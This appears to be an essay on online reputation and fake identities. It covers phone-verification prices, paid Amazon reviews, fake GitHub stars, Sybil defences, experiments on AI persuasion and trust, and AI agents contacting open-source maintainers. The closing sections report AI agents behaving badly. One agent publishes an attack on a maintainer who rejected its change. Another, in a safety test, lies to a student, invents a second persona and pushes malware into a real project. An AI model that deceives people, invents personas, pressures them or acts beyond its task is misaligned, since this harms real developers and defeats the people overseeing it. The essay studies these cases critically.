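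*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only a trusted certifying authority can eliminate Sybil attacks. It adds that he gave no method for ensuring that the authority certifies each party only once.

Douceur noticed that some networks already relied on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, they identified computers by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. Most online platforms now rely on phone numbers in a similar way and text a code to the user before activating an account. How well this check works depends on the controls on who can get a phone number.

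### The price of a phone number

In December 2025, Cambridge researchers launched an index of the cost of getting past this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the paper behind it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Vendors buy SIM cards in bulk and sell the use of each number to people who want to verify an account. The table shows prices for Malaysian numbers on 23 December 2025, reported by the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2025).

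| Platform | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | $1.42 | $1,420 |
| Telegram | $0.66 | $660 |
| Facebook | $0.18 | $180 |
| TikTok | $0.13 | $130 |
| X | $0.05 | $50 |
| Discord | $0.01 | $10 |

Prices also depend on the country. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* gives prices of nearly $5 for Japan and around $3 for Australia, where SIM cards cost more and the rules are stricter. The Jerusalem Post puts the typical price below 30 cents, while a page from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index puts it at about 50 cents. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told the Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

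These prices cover only the verification, and an account with friends and years of activity would cost more. But a new pseudonym on Facebook costs only 18 cents.

### Five stars and a refund

A good fake review on Amazon costs much more than a phone number, because the reviewer has to buy the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied how sellers recruit these reviewers in private Facebook groups. It found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each. After the reviewer posts a five-star review, the seller refunds the purchase through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also offered a payment, which averaged $6.24.

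Sellers encouraged long reviews with photos and typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting. They accepted only people in the United States who had reviewed products before. So the reviewers were mostly real customers with real accounts, and Douceur's certifying authority would have approved them. Checking identities limits how many reviews one person can write, but it doesn't stop a seller from paying many people to write them.

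The researchers calculated when a fake review pays for itself. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19, including the product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and the PayPal fee. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review has to bring in 2.4 extra sales to break even. If the product cost $20 to make, the review would have to bring in about eight. So at the same price, a seller whose product costs less to make has more to gain from fake reviews.

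Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked posts from the groups and found the products on Amazon, producing a sample of about 1,500. Few were brand new. The median product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products, and earlier fake reviews may have contributed to the higher rating.

| Measure | Change after the seller began recruiting | How long it lasted |
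| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of new reviews | From 4.3 to 4.5 stars at the peak | Two to four weeks |
| New reviews per week | Roughly doubled | More than a month, but fell once recruiting stopped |
| Estimated sales per week | From about 16 units to 20 | Several weeks, but fell once recruiting stopped |
| Position in search results | Improved | Still better two months after recruiting stopped |

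The reviews may not explain all of the extra sales. Many sellers cut their prices and advertised more at the same time, and the reviewers' own purchases count as sales too.

In March 2020, Amazon purged far more reviews than usual, which allowed a better test. Sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers at about that time. Those products gained hardly any reviews, and their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products whose sellers recruited at other times improved by about 16%. Reviewers presumably bought the products in both groups, so most of the gap should come from the reviews rather than the purchases. The size of the effect is uncertain, because 74 is a small number and those products were older than the others. But the direction was the same under different definitions of the purge period.

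The benefits didn't last once sellers stopped recruiting. Sales fell, and new reviews became worse than before the campaign, with many more one-star ratings. The youngest products in the sample did worst. Among those on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, over 20% of new ratings were one star two months after it ended. A good new product does need a first record, as Pallais's freelancers needed a first job, but these sellers seem to have been hiding poor quality. The economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas had argued in 2006 that fake reviews could help buyers if good sellers used them most, which doesn't seem to have happened here.

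Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample. It seems to have targeted the right reviews, but it took an average of more than 100 days to delete them, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of the market in which sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units, while honest sellers lost market share.

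### The American ban

Fake reviews were unlawful in the United States even before a more specific rule took effect on 21 October 2024. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a company that had bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement. According to JD Supra's *Early Reviews Are In*, the 2024 rule prohibits creating, selling or spreading reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer had any experience with the product. That seems to cover a review by a language model posing as a customer. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the rule also covers reviews by company insiders or their relatives who don't disclose the connection.

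The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counted as one violation, a 1 in 2,700 chance of the maximum penalty would roughly double the expected cost of a $19 review.

The first public enforcement action came on 22 December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that the letters are not formal findings of liability. In August 2026, KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still cited them as a sign of a stricter approach. Many sellers may also be hard to reach. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used US trademark records to trace the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

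### Six million suspicious stars

Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can give a project a star. Programmers use the number of stars to choose software, and some investors use it to judge start-ups. Merchants sell stars for 10 cents to $2 each.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within 30 days of each other. A merchant who promises to deliver stars quickly can hardly avoid producing at least one of these patterns, because his accounts must either be disposable or work together.

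The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on GitHub and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. The researchers could not prove that any particular star was fake, but 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from the site by the time the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample. The practice grew quickly in 2024. That July, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

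Fake stars brought GitHub projects little real attention. According to the researchers' statistical model, a project that doubled the fake stars it received in one month could expect about 5% more real stars the next month, compared with about 29% more if it had doubled its real stars. After two months, the effect of fake stars turned slightly negative. The fake stars may not have caused this, since a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project. Only 78 of the suspected projects appeared in an archive of GitHub's list of trending projects.

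A thief may need a good reputation only briefly. Most of the suspected projects seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and 84% were active for less than ten days. One project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, and its code stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use a fake reputation to become a maintainer of important software, but they found no evidence of anyone using fake stars this way. Stars would probably have helped Jia Tan much less than real patches did.

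### Counting links instead of accounts

If accounts are easy to create, a network can defend itself by examining the links between them. Haifeng Yu and colleagues proposed two defences of this kind, SybilGuard in 2006 and SybilLimit in 2008. An attacker can easily create a million false accounts and link them to each other. But a link between a false account and an honest user, which Yu and colleagues call an attack edge, requires the honest user to accept it.

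In SybilGuard, each account traces a random route from friend to friend, and an account accepts a stranger if their routes cross. In a well-connected network of n honest users, routes of roughly √n log n steps are long enough for those of honest users to cross almost every time. A route that starts among the false accounts can reach the honest part of the network only over an attack edge, a link between a false account and an honest user. Fixed rules at each account send all routes that arrive over the same link along the same path, and the users on that path have room for only as many of them as a route has steps.

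SybilLimit uses many more routes, but each is only about log n steps long. With g attack edges, the number of false accounts that an honest user accepts is therefore at most on the order of

g √n log n for SybilGuard, and g log n for SybilLimit.

In a network of a million people, one relationship between an attacker and an honest person would let in about 20,000 false accounts under SybilGuard but only about 20 under SybilLimit, ignoring constant factors. Beyond that limit, the attacker can get more false accounts accepted only by forming more relationships with honest people.

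The defence's guarantees hold only if links between honest users and false accounts are fairly rare and the honest users are well connected to each other. A remote village whose members know few outsiders can look much like a cluster of false accounts, so the defence might exclude it. Links can also be easy to form, as many were in the LinkedIn experiments, and an attacker could collect a lot of them. A network could require links that are harder to form, such as a loan or a year of working together, but it would then also exclude many honest newcomers.

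### Accounts that can hold a conversation

In the GitHub study, 78% of the accounts in suspected campaigns did almost nothing except give stars. Another 15% also published code, and the researchers could not always tell whether these belonged to real people.

According to NATO figures from 2022–23 on the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index page, 10 euros could buy 10,000 fake likes or 200 fake comments. A comment therefore cost 50 times as much as a like, perhaps because somebody had to write it. Language models remove much of that work, so one operator could give each fake account its own interests and have it reply to people for months.

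In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2025 preprint of a paper that appeared in *Science* in 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them. Part of their argument rests on earlier research, which found that AI tools can increase the output of propaganda without making it less credible, and can cheaply write falsehoods that seem more human than those written by people. The swarms themselves are a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues call them an emerging threat and say their ultimate impact is not predetermined.

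Language models don't lower the price of phone numbers or of the products that verified reviewers have to buy. They are more likely to weaken defences that look for accounts with little sign of activity. A seller of fake GitHub stars could also avoid the 30-day pattern by spreading the stars over a year, but could then no longer promise a customer 100 stars within days.

Trust-graph defences would work less well if many people accepted links from accounts that were merely pleasant to talk to. In the network of a million people, 10,000 such links could let in about 200,000 false accounts, even with SybilLimit in place.

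## Chatbots that win strangers' trust: what experiments show

Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication at the University of Kansas, estimated that two people need roughly 50 hours together to go from acquaintances to casual friends, 90 to become friends and over 200 to become close friends, according to the university's *How to make friends?* (2018). He surveyed 355 adults who were getting to know someone new after a move, and then 112 students, according to Well+Good's *Here’s How Many Hours It Takes to Go From Stranger to BFF*. He asked how many hours they had spent with the other person and how close they felt.

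Forming a friendship takes more than time together. Florida Tech's *Time & Close Friendship* reports that the kind of talk also mattered, and that people who stayed acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks. People also spend more time with those they already like, so some of the hours result from the friendship rather than cause it.

A person who spent two hours a day making friends could make about fourteen casual friends in a year, or three close ones. An AI could make far more at once, but each casual friendship would still take seven weeks at an hour a day. It could win people over faster only if they trusted it before they considered it a friend.

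### A week of texting

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks or months, then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people, 87% handled first contact and trust-building. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could do the trust-building.

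Researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would be texting two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was an AI, which denied being one. The other was a person from the researchers' university who had received six hours of training. Both tried to build a platonic friendship with the volunteer, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

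The volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. The AI persuaded 46% to install the app it suggested, compared with 18% for the human partner. Some briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them decided it was a person. One said afterwards that they couldn't believe their new friend wasn't real.

In a sample of 22, those percentages mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human partners' app. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four also installed the AI's app, and about 18% of the time if nobody installed both. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and the human partners had far less practice than real scammers.

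The AI's advantage was clearest in emotional trust. Its lead in reliability, which a lender would care about more, was small enough to be due to chance. Still, some people did a stranger a small favour after a week of texting that required less than two hours in total.

### Fifteen minutes of deep talk

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested an even shorter encounter of about 15 minutes. In the study, 492 students in Germany answered a series of questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Some made small talk, while others discussed personal matters such as their most treasured memory. The researchers had collected the partners' answers beforehand from six people and from an AI playing six invented students, but the participants thought the exchange was live.

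After deep talk with a partner they believed was human, students rated their closeness at 4.48 on a nine-point scale if an AI had written the partner's answers and 3.85 if a person had. After small talk, closeness ratings were higher when a person had written the answers (4.33 versus 3.82), though that difference could be due to chance.

The AI's characters revealed more about themselves in deep talk, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. Confiding in someone usually shows trust, because the listener might laugh or repeat the secret. Students seem to have responded to the AI's openness even though it was no evidence of trust, since the AI risked nothing and its characters' memories were invented.

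Believing that a partner was an AI reduced closeness but did not prevent it. In the deep-talk conversations, students who thought they were talking to an AI rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who thought they were talking to a person. Both groups read the same answers, so the label must have caused the difference. The students who saw the AI label also wrote shorter answers, but their closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation.

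Human partners produced a similar rise, so most of the speed came from the exercise, which psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but they dropped it because almost half the students sent their partner the maximum amount, leaving too little variation to compare the groups.

### Secret accounts on Reddit

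On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts and gives results for the 478 that were still there afterwards.

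| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
| --- | --- |
| AI that had guessed the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI that had seen only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's past successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The accounts also earned more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. According to the summary, no user raised the concern that an AI might be writing the comments. But Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of press coverage, reports that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users.

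The karma shows that strangers liked the comments, but it gave the accounts no authority over the forum. Reddit banned the accounts once it learned who was behind them, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025).

Some of the persuasion may have come from false credentials rather than good arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Because of these invented histories, the experiment cannot show how well the AI would have done as an anonymous stranger or if it had disclosed that it was an AI.

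The comparison with human users is also uneven. The AI system wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the one that another model judged best, while the 3% figure includes people who commented in a hurry. The version that guessed personal traits did beat 98% of users who had earned many deltas. But more than half of the posts were left out of the analysis because they had been deleted. If posters who kept their original opinion were more likely to delete, the AI's success rates are too high.

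The main ethical objection is that the users never agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. The journalist Vivian Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", and that the moderators alerted the forum's 3.8 million members. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked each comment before it was posted. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, gave the team some credit for those checks but condemned the project.

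The researchers argued that the benefits of understanding AI persuasion outweighed the harm. They later abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A less intrusive method was available. OpenAI had already tested its models on an offline archive of the same forum, and the moderators considered this acceptable.

### Debate champions and canvassers

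A much larger set of experiments used volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people gave their opinion of a British policy, discussed it with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and gave their opinion again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human.

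The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further the AI moved opinions.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
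| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still won.

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

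Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of the difference, since groups that made more claims changed more minds. It can't explain all of the difference, because the coached debaters did as well as the slowed-down AI while making only about five claims per conversation, compared with about twelve for the AI.

In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

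Most of this persuasion wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI chatbots reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and that the effect persisted for a month.

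The AI did all this without any track record, but persuading someone is different from winning their trust. A woman who changes her mind about a policy can weigh the arguments herself, and she loses little if the persuader has poor judgment. She would risk much more by relying on the persuader to look after her savings.

People in these experiments still had to take the facts on trust. They were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found both about equally persuasive. Apparently, people trust a stranger enough from the start to accept the stranger's factual claims.

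### When people know it is an AI

In most of these experiments, people did not know they were dealing with an AI. When they do know, they often cooperate less. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, calls this the "machine penalty". In one 2019 experiment it describes, telling people that their partner was a bot made them less willing to cooperate, even though the bot behaved cooperatively.

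People may cooperate less with an artificial partner without trusting it less. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an artificial partner that performed equally well. It found no significant difference in how much people trusted the two, although the evidence was ambiguous for trust that people reported rather than showed in their behaviour. But people were noticeably less generous to artificial partners and felt less guilt towards them. The studies were published between 2003 and 2024, so many used systems much simpler than today's.

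If people will rely on an AI but don't feel they owe it anything, the AI could do many favours and still have none of the social capital that Coleman called credit slips. It might do better to work through a person or company that people do feel obliged to repay.

Some experiments also find that people cooperate no less with an AI than with a human. In *Playing Against the Machine*, a 2026 experiment, people played a repeated game in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Once the players could exchange messages, they cooperated with an AI at least as much as with a human. The most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's last move, while the most common one against the AI was to cooperate whatever it did. Cooperating unconditionally works well with an honest AI, but a dishonest one could easily exploit it.

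In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people's contributions to a group depended on how the rest of the group behaved, not on whether one teammate was labeled as an AI. However, the players saw only anonymous group totals, so they could not reward or punish the AI individually.

Making an AI seem more human does not reliably win trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) tested this in several countries with a game in which people could send points to an AI in the hope of getting more back. The players knew their partner was an AI and that it was trying to maximise its own points. The effects of a more humanlike design differed between countries.

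Warning people about an AI's manipulative tactics may reduce its influence more than telling them it is an AI. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), trust in an AI's good intentions averaged 3.51 among participants who saw warnings about the manipulative tactics it was using on them, compared with 5.02 among those who saw no warnings. The AI also changed the warned participants' beliefs less. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

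In the warning experiment, both groups trusted AI in general less after they learned what the AI had been doing. One manipulative system may therefore damage the reputation of other systems that weren't involved.

### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The best evidence that familiarity reduces the penalty comes from studies of people who use AI to help with their work, rather than of AI systems acting alone. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust when they disclosed that they had used AI. The loss was smaller, but did not disappear, among people with positive views of AI.

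Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, looked for the same penalty at Microsoft, where almost all of the 447 engineers they studied used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly varied labels. The engineers rated both the code and its author lower when the author was labeled as junior, but labeling the author as having used AI made no detectable difference.

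Butler and colleagues compare this with a study at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI 9% less competent on average, but almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who didn't use AI themselves.

These results fit the idea that the penalty fades as AI use spreads, but they don't prove it. People who like AI are more likely to adopt it, so adopters may never have had the prejudice. The researchers also didn't check whether each Microsoft engineer had noticed the label, so some may have missed it. A better test would repeat the experiment with similar people every few years.

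The Microsoft engineers were also judging code that a named colleague would be responsible for, whereas an AI that asks for trust on its own behalf has no such colleague. In 2024, the German students, all 35 or younger, still felt less close to a partner labeled as an AI. The penalty for being an AI could therefore disappear for code long before it does for friendship.

### From one person to an institution

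Gressel and colleagues required volunteers to text their partners every day. Outside a laboratory, most people would ignore a message from a stranger, so the experiment skipped a difficult first step, much as Pallais did when she hired beginners at random. The favours, installing a harmless app or giving away part of a £1 bonus, were also small and very different from signing a contract.

An institution is harder to win over than a person because several people usually have to agree. A loan officer who enjoys talking to an AI may still need a colleague's signature and a file that an auditor will accept. If an AI befriends a thousand people who have never met, none of them can vouch for it to the others. The Medici also had followers who did not know each other, but those followers depended on the family for marriages, loans and protection, while the chatbots in these experiments offered only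 conversation.

Institutions are also slow. A bill may take a year to pass, and by then the effect of one persuasive conversation would mostly have worn off. An AI could keep talking to the same officials, but none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect. An AI would also have to compete with people the officials already knew, such as a senator's former assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to their audience, and they caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts.

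This protection is weaker where one person can act alone. Lasse Collin could make Jia Tan a maintainer of XZ Utils without asking anyone, and the Arup employee could make the transfers himself. In such cases, an AI that won that one person's trust would get past the main safeguard.

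## AI agents among open-source maintainers

Many open-source maintainers can accept a stranger's code without asking anyone else, as Lasse Collin could. In 2026, AI agents began approaching maintainers outside of experiments, and three of these encounters are publicly documented in enough detail to compare.

### Kai Gritun's two weeks

Kai Gritun, a programmer whose GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026, was an AI agent. *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the security company Socket found the account had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several of them, including changes to Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, two major programming tools.

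These maintainers did not know that they were dealing with an AI. Neither Gritun's GitHub profile nor its business website mentioned that it was one. But the maintainers did not have to trust Gritun much, because they could read each change, test it and ask for improvements. The agent took part in technical discussions of its changes, and its code was good enough to pass review.

Since 103 requests went to 95 projects, at least 87 projects received only one. Gritun asked for a little attention from each project, whereas Jia Tan spent months winning over one tired maintainer. At about seven requests a day, Gritun could also have many rejected and still build up a list of accepted changes. Apostol doesn't say how many requests were accepted, and someone who sees only that list can't tell how many were rejected.

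The agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid help, citing its accepted changes as proof of competence and taking payment in cryptocurrency. Someone at Nx had judged that a particular change was good, but nobody there had recommended Gritun for paid work. A busy reader could easily mistake the accepted change for such a recommendation.

Apostol says a human would need months to build such a reputation. That may be true of the list of changes, but over months of work, others normally also learn whether a contributor fixes their own mistakes and stays with a project when the work gets dull. Two weeks gave nobody much chance to learn this about Gritun. Apostol mentions no paying customers. One recipient of the emails, Nolan Lawson, turned out to work for Socket, and Gritun did tell him it was an AI.

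A person was probably behind the account. The email to Lawson seems to have come from someone's own computer, and a person would presumably have collected any money. It is unclear how much that person told the agent to do.

### A rejected change and an angry post

Matplotlib is a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small speed improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request.

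The change was about as small and easy to check as Gritun's, but Shambaugh had other reasons to turn it down. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires human involvement in new contributions to limit the burden on volunteers. He had also found the improvement himself, and had spent more time describing and measuring it than he would have needed to make it, to give a beginner a chance to learn and join the community. That effort could be wasted if an agent made the change, even if it did the job well.

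Rathbun's website also identified Rathbun as an AI. The maintainers who accepted Gritun's changes had no such warning, and some might have refused them if they had known.

On 11 February, the agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh, according to the AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page. It had researched him and written about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. Open Source For You's *GitHub Machine Accounts In Spotlight After AI Agent Shames Project Maintainer* quotes a comment in which the agent told him, "Judge the code, not the coder." Shambaugh thought it was trying to shame him into accepting the change. He didn't accept it, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-specific to be worth having.

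Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. The agent seems to have hurt his reputation with some readers in a few days, without gaining anything from the person whose approval it needed.

The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw their response as an example of reputation working properly, because the site needed its readers' trust. By contrast, Rathbun's owner was anonymous and could copy the agent or restart it under another name.

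### How far a person directed the attack

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a social experiment, apologised, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the operator's statement, with Shambaugh's analysis. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator's later replies were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

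The agent also had a personality file, which it could edit. The file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down if it was right. The operator did not know when that instruction was added, so either the operator or the agent may have written it.

Shambaugh gave 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. According to his post in the AI Incident Database, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He also thought nobody could have done the research and writing by hand so quickly.

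This is good evidence that a human didn't write the attack, but weaker evidence that a human didn't ask for it, since that could have taken one short message. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. But the agent published an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like deliberate trolling. Shambaugh's 75% estimate seems reasonable. Even if he is right, a person chose the agent's task and told it to answer maintainers without asking first.

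### Nineteen acts in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced AI models can do. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, several agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. Their task was to solve a security challenge in a simulated computer network. The figures in this table come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

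| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Unsanctioned acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the nine acts in the table were part of one agent's sustained effort to get harmful code into a real project, not separate attempts to deceive a maintainer.

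The conditions made misbehaviour easier than it would be in ordinary use. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the models to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and it had no system to monitor the test live.

Some of the instructions were also wrong. Anthropic said these instructions ruled out the intended route, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). But AISI found that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed.

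Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed the design of the test more than the model. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. That is a fair point about the hacking, but the agent also invented a German engineer without being asked to.

### The student and the German engineer

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships and got none of them. He decided to improve his record on GitHub and looked for projects that needed help. One was myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. Demir found malware hidden in a change to the program that a user called miraholt31 had just proposed.

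Miraholt31 was an agent running Mythos 5. It had wrongly concluded that getting its code into myNetwork would help it solve the test.

After Demir posted a public warning, the agent edited its code, insisted that the change was safe, and claimed that the suspicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing (SC Media, 2026). The agent then joined in from a second account, posing as Lena Brandt, an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork, had reviewed the change herself and thought it would be helpful.

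To anyone reading the page, Demir now looked like one stranger disagreeing with two others, one of whom seemed to have no stake. The replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", he told Reuters in an interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He thought he was arguing with a human because the other side was clearly lying.

But he could examine the code, so he did not have to decide whom to believe. He ran it in a sealed-off environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help assess it. Both checks supported his warning. The creator of myNetwork eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons".

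Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives a slightly different order of events, in which the maintainer refused the change before the false accounts began pressing for it, and again afterwards. Reuters checked its version against archived messages and emails from the time.

The agent tried to tailor its stories to their readers. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that it signed one bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. It also emailed developers directly and considered returning under a new identity. GitHub later suspended the false accounts.

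One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The accounts had little reputation to pass on.

### Telling the agent that its targets were real

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on 23 October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI explicitly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model sometimes stated that an attack would cause harm and then carried on. During attacks, it often wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the targets were simulated.

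Anthropic replayed the episode many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026). Kumari adds that AISI saw other models carry out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Infobae reports that when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's own notes before the attack to warn that it might harm real people, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic called this tendency to continue "momentum", because the model treated its earlier progress notes as confirmation that the plan was sound.

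It is unclear why Anthropic's early warning had a large effect and AISI's information had none. The timing may have differed, or the model may have given more weight to a warning in its own notes. Either way, Demir probably could not have stopped the agent by convincing it that he was a real person. The project was safe only because someone checked the code and the creator rejected it.

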